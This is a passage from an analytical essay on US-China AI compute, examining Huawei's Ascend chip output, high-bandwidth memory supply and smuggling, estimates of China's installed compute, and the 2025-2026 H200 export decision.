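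The total of 1.5 million is only a model's median, although the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship the same number. The 950DT is the most doubtful part because Huawei planned to release it in the fourth quarter, and a short delay could push most of the 320,000 units into 2027. The plan that Bloomberg's sources described in 2025 was much smaller, with 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 units of a four-die successor. Those chips would use all 1.6 million dies in the plan, leaving none for a 950PR.

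Revenue gives a rough check on the figure of 1.5 million chips. If Huawei sells that many, the $12 billion it hoped for comes to $8,000 a chip (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*). That seems low, since Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT and estimates that the Chinese company Cambricon got about $8,500 in 2025 for a chip with half the power of a 950. Huawei may sell the 950PR cheaply and keep many chips for its own cloud, which would not show up as sales. Otherwise, 1.5 million is probably too high.

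### How long did the foreign memory last?

Epoch AI's calculation falls between Heim's "next few years" and the end of 2025, when Patel and colleagues expected the HBM to be gone. It starts with 13 million stacks and assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of them, or 10.4 million. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. If a fifth of the packages failed, these used up 7.6 million stacks:

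- (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million

The remaining 2.8 million were enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after losses. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because HBM smuggled in 2025 left Huawei with some of its stockpile, which Epoch AI expects it to use up in 2026.

The two depletion dates may differ because the counts start at different times. Epoch AI subtracts only production from late 2024 onwards. All the production that SemiAnalysis estimates for 2024 and 2025 would, with the same losses, use 10.1 million stacks, almost exactly Huawei's share. The right starting point depends on whether chips made in early 2024 used those 13 million stacks or memory that Huawei had bought earlier.

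Either way, "the next few years" was too optimistic, because the memory lasted one to two years after the ban. It would have run out sooner if Huawei had built 910Cs as fast as its supply of dies allowed. In August 2025, Heim told ChinaTalk that China was struggling to get HBM and could not yet produce even HBM3, a generation Nvidia was already moving beyond.

Smuggling is the hardest source to measure. Epoch AI estimated it from the monthly revenues of CoAsia and Faraday, the two companies in the solder scheme, by counting revenue above the usual level as sales of smuggled HBM and converting it at $15 a gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. If that trade had already ended, as Patel and colleagues believed, and nothing replaced it, removing the 80,000 smuggled-memory 950DTs from the 2026 estimate would lower the total by only about 5 percent.

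CXMT matters much more from here on. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and would reach 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Those two assumptions cut its 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, so the 240,000 figure could be much too high or too low. Epoch AI also expects CXMT's stacks to be eight dies high rather than twelve, which would limit the first 950DTs to 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 144.

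Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba and others expand. On these assumptions, chips with Chinese HBM would not match Huawei's 2026 production until 2028, when they would provide around 1 million H100-equivalents a year. Huawei reached its 2026 total with the help of foreign stockpiles, smuggling and slower memory.

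## Did the United States keep the compute lead that Heim expected?

In spring 2025, Heim expected the West to make at least five times as many AI chips as China that year, with 10 to 20 times the computing power. He estimated that the United States had roughly 10 times as much total compute as China, counting both old and new chips. He also thought Chinese models would probably match American ones in quality by the end of the year.

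The claim about total compute is less precise than it sounds. A chart in the RAND version of Heim's commentary puts the United States' share at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent, a ratio of about 6 to 1.

### Annual output

Heim's forecast for 2025 was good on both the number of chips and their total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips that year and Huawei made about 800,000, a ratio of 5.6 to 1. Nvidia's chips were also faster. About 80 percent of them were reportedly Blackwells, each worth about two and a half H100s, and the rest were older Hoppers. Together they were equivalent to very roughly 10 million H100s, or 19 times Huawei's output. Adding other Chinese designers would lower that ratio, and adding Google, Amazon and AMD would raise it.

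Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in 2026 to shrink in number of chips but grow in computing power. It forecasts that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips to Huawei's 1.5 million, about four times as many. In computing power, it forecasts 23 million H100-equivalents to 880,000, a lead of 26 to 1. Nvidia moved on to faster chips, while Huawei's new ones were slower than the 910C.

Other estimates give Huawei a similar or smaller share:

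| Estimate | Year | Huawei's computing power as a share of the American side's |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2026 | under 4% of Nvidia's |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 2025 | about 5% of Nvidia's |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 2026 | about 4% of Nvidia's |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 2027 | about 2% of Nvidia's |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 | 1–2% of US production |

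In the Council on Foreign Relations' high case, Huawei's output grows from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. If Huawei made half as many chips, its share would fall to 1 percent by 2027.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, was the most pessimistic about Huawei. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026) quoted the institute's estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. A B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, so the top of Huawei's range is about 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. The 950PR, which doesn't use HBM, accounts for 380,000 of Epoch AI's total. Without that chip, the total would be much closer to the institute's estimate.

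### Installed compute

Huawei's output is a poor measure of China's compute because Chinese companies also buy chips from other Chinese designers, import them legally, smuggle them and rent them in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count the compute from all these sources, using chips acquired up to roughly the end of 2025.

| Where the compute comes from | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
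|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Huawei's Ascends supply about 700,000 of these, a quarter of the total. Most of the other Chinese designers' chips are slow, so together they supply only about 200,000, even though Alibaba alone had sold an estimated 470,000 chips.

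Rented chips are the largest and least certain item. ChinaTalk estimated them with a simulation based on what is known about particular projects, mainly a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's owner. It doubted that Chinese labs could use rented chips for large training runs, citing the delay in sending data over long distances. That seems wrong, since most training traffic passes between chips in the same data centre.

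ChinaTalk's figure for smuggling may be too low. Feith cited a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, or about a third of China's compute. Using that estimate instead raises the total for chips inside China from 1.8 million to 2 million.

A companion article, also titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, started from the demand for training and running Chinese models and reached nearly the same total. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the result depends heavily on the share of China's chips working at a given moment. The article puts that share at 10 to 30 percent, and each percentage point changes the total by about 186,000 H100-equivalents.

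ChinaTalk compared its total for China with Epoch AI's figure of about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That would be about 14 million H100-equivalents, five times China's total. The lead reaches 10 to 1 only if the comparison leaves out the compute China rents and counts every chip outside China as American. Heim's chart, which showed 6 to 1, was therefore more accurate than his text.

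According to the website *US vs China*, Epoch AI's catalogue of large clusters listed 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 110,000 in China in March 2025, around the time of Heim's commentary. That is a ratio of about 8 to 1, but the catalogue covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance, and Chinese clusters may be harder to find.

The US lead probably grew in 2026. Nvidia's expected output for that year alone exceeds the 20 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's comparison. To keep its share of the world total, China would have to add more than 3 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei would supply less than a third of them.

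### What a shortage of compute prevents

Heim did not expect this lead to stop China from building good models. In the RAND commentary, he compared compute to factory equipment. A company with one production line can still make a flagship product, but it cannot make many products at once or serve a large market, and each unit costs more to make. Training a leading model takes only a fraction of a big AI company's compute, so China can find enough for its most important projects. A shortage instead limits how many models a country can train at the same time, how many companies can compete at the frontier and how many people can use the resulting models.

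Heim thought the last of these mattered most. He asked readers to think of AI systems as "virtual employees", whose number depends on the chips available to run them. With 10 times the compute, the United States could put 10 times as many to work in drug discovery, logistics or AI research, and the benefits would compound as the economy grew.

There is good evidence that Chinese companies are short of compute. Feith noted that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly called it the main constraint on their ambitions. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Beijing caused some of that shortage, however, by holding up imports at the time.

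The prediction about the number of companies has less support. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) described Chinese AI as split among dozens of developers, and Baidu's chief executive had complained that the country had too many language models. Few of those developers were at the frontier, but scarce compute had not reduced the industry to one or two firms.

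### Did Chinese models catch up?

Chinese models came close to matching American ones, but later than Heim forecast and without fully catching up. Stanford's *AI Index 2026*, as quoted by *US vs China*, put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. On benchmarks, that is close enough to parity for Heim's forecast to look reasonable. In December 2026, though, the strongest public models were still American, and the best Chinese open-weight models were some months behind.

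Heim's wider argument can still hold despite a narrow benchmark gap, since he had called such a gap "neither permanent nor strategically decisive". It would be weaker if Chinese models had both caught up with American ones and spread as widely on a fraction of the chips.

American compute may also have contributed to Chinese progress. Feith accused Chinese labs of large-scale distillation, which means asking a competitor's model huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. A lab that does this gets some of the benefit of the original training without repeating it. That would help explain how the gap between models can narrow while the gap in compute does not, but Feith did not estimate how much of the progress came from distillation.

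### Can China make up for weaker chips?

National chip totals may be the wrong measure of whether China can keep up. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but argued that China needs only enough chips in one place for one lab to keep up. It estimated that China could already match the largest American training cluster of the time, with about 100,000 chips, and might later reach 300,000 to 500,000.

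Heim had conceded most of this, but concentrating chips would tie up much of China's supply. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, nearly as many as ChinaTalk counted in all of China. About half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training, so a Chinese lab could match that part with roughly half the country's chips, if their owners handed them over. It would then have to keep pace with OpenAI, whose compute had quadrupled in each of the past two years. CSIS also expected concentrating chips to stop working once a single model needs millions of them, perhaps by 2030.

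Huawei's answer is to connect more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, has 72 Blackwells in one rack. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei's system has almost twice the computing power, 3.6 times the memory capacity and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth, but draws 4.1 times as much electricity. They thought China could accept that because it has plenty of electricity and is short of silicon.

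But each CloudMatrix system needs many chips, so the 653,000 910Cs that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2025 would fill only 1,700 systems. Connecting chips makes them more useful for large jobs but doesn't add to China's total compute, so CloudMatrix is stronger evidence against doubts about Huawei's engineering than against Heim's argument about quantity.

All the chips in the CloudMatrix 384 can communicate at full speed at once, as they can in Nvidia's rack, but those in Huawei's next system, which has 8,192 chips, cannot, according to Epoch AI. Distant chips have to share links, so programmers must keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Models made of many small "experts", only a few of which handle each piece of text, suit this design fairly well. Huawei has not published the figures that would show how well it handles other work.

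### Does the H100-equivalent exaggerate the lead?

For running models, it probably does. An H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100 because its arithmetic is slow, but its fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at answering users' questions, as ChinaTalk acknowledged. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s. If each counted as one H100, China's total would rise from 2.8 million to 4.1 million, and the five American companies' lead would shrink from 5 to 1 to about 3.5 to 1. That matters for Heim's argument in particular, because it rests on how widely each country can deploy AI. (A fair count would also have to give American chips credit for their memory.)

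Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, based on Epoch AI's unit counts and each chip's published bandwidth. Nvidia's lead on this measure is about 18 to 1, rather than 26 to 1.

Software, by contrast, favors Nvidia. Programs for its chips use CUDA, a set of tools that developers have refined since 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is younger, and developers complain of bugs, crashes and poor documentation, according to Blablová and Rahman. They found that developers had used Western hardware to train more than 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

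Chinese labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them, but this could change. Labs that have to use Ascends will find the faults in CANN, and Huawei can fix them, much as Nvidia improved CUDA with help from its own customers.

### More memory by 2030

The U.S. lead that Heim expected could also shrink if China learned to make HBM in large quantities. Epoch AI examined an optimistic case in which Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30 percent of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as Epoch expects at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least 13 times its 2026 output.

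Nvidia would still be well ahead. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, so even if Nvidia's output stopped growing that year, it would be about seven times Huawei's.

Huawei gains less from extra memory than one might expect because its chips do less with it. Counting only memory made in China, Epoch AI breaks the gap in 2026 and 2028 into two factors:

- 2026: 73 times as much usable HBM × 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte ≈ 200
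- 2028: 11 times as much usable HBM × 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte ≈ 100

Nvidia's advantage in memory falls steeply, but its advantage in chip design more than triples. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area. Huawei plans to get around this by stacking logic dies, a method it calls LogicFolding, but its roadmap has no Ascend chip built that way until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack more advanced dies in 2028.

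Smuggling would not close the gap either. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled 10 times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers provided, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still make only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

All of this depends on Nvidia more than quadrupling its output between 2026 and 2028, and on its customers getting enough electricity to run the chips. Even then, Huawei would be much closer to Nvidia than it was in 2026 if the optimistic case for Chinese memory holds. Nvidia would have to roughly quadruple its output again by 2030 to restore its 2026 lead of 26 to 1.

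### The decision to sell H200s

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 is similar to the H100 but has faster memory, and it has more than six times the H20's processing power.

The Council on Foreign Relations attributed the decision partly to concern that Huawei was becoming a viable competitor, which would make the export controls less useful. White House officials reportedly expected a few million 910Cs, several times Epoch AI's later figure, so they seem to have overrated Huawei considerably. They had other reasons as well. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) mentions a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

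The Council on Foreign Relations warned that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. Those chips would have had more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output, based on Epoch AI's later figures.

Sales were far below that, mainly because Beijing limited them. The United States began reviewing licence applications individually in January 2026 and approved 10 Chinese companies as buyers, but China had received no H200s as of April, according to Feith. In July, Chinese officials were reportedly prepared to allow fewer than 200,000, for training only, and wanted companies to run their models on Chinese chips. AsiaOne, citing anonymous sources, reported that by early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each and about 600,000 more were sitting in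 Hong Kong.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At about $35,000 each, roughly the mainland price a year earlier, that would be only about 70,000 H200s. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of its sales of the chips stockpiled in Hong Kong, or the figure of 600,000 is too high.

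The Council on Foreign Relations had called China's earlier refusal of H20s "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". That explanation is harder to accept after Beijing spent most of a year restricting a much better chip. Feith suggested that some officials might want to make Chinese labs depend on Huawei, while others were waiting for Blackwells or already had better chips through other routes.

Chinese companies kept buying from Nvidia. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and comply with the export rules. The order's list price was over $35 billion, nearly three times what Huawei hoped to earn from AI chips in 2026. If Nvidia delivers the cards, they could add more to China's compute than the H200s did.

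Chinese companies may find it harder to rent chips under a rule issued in November by BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026). The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip controls. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Rented chips make up about 1 million of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's count, so strict enforcement could deprive China of more compute than Huawei makes in a year.
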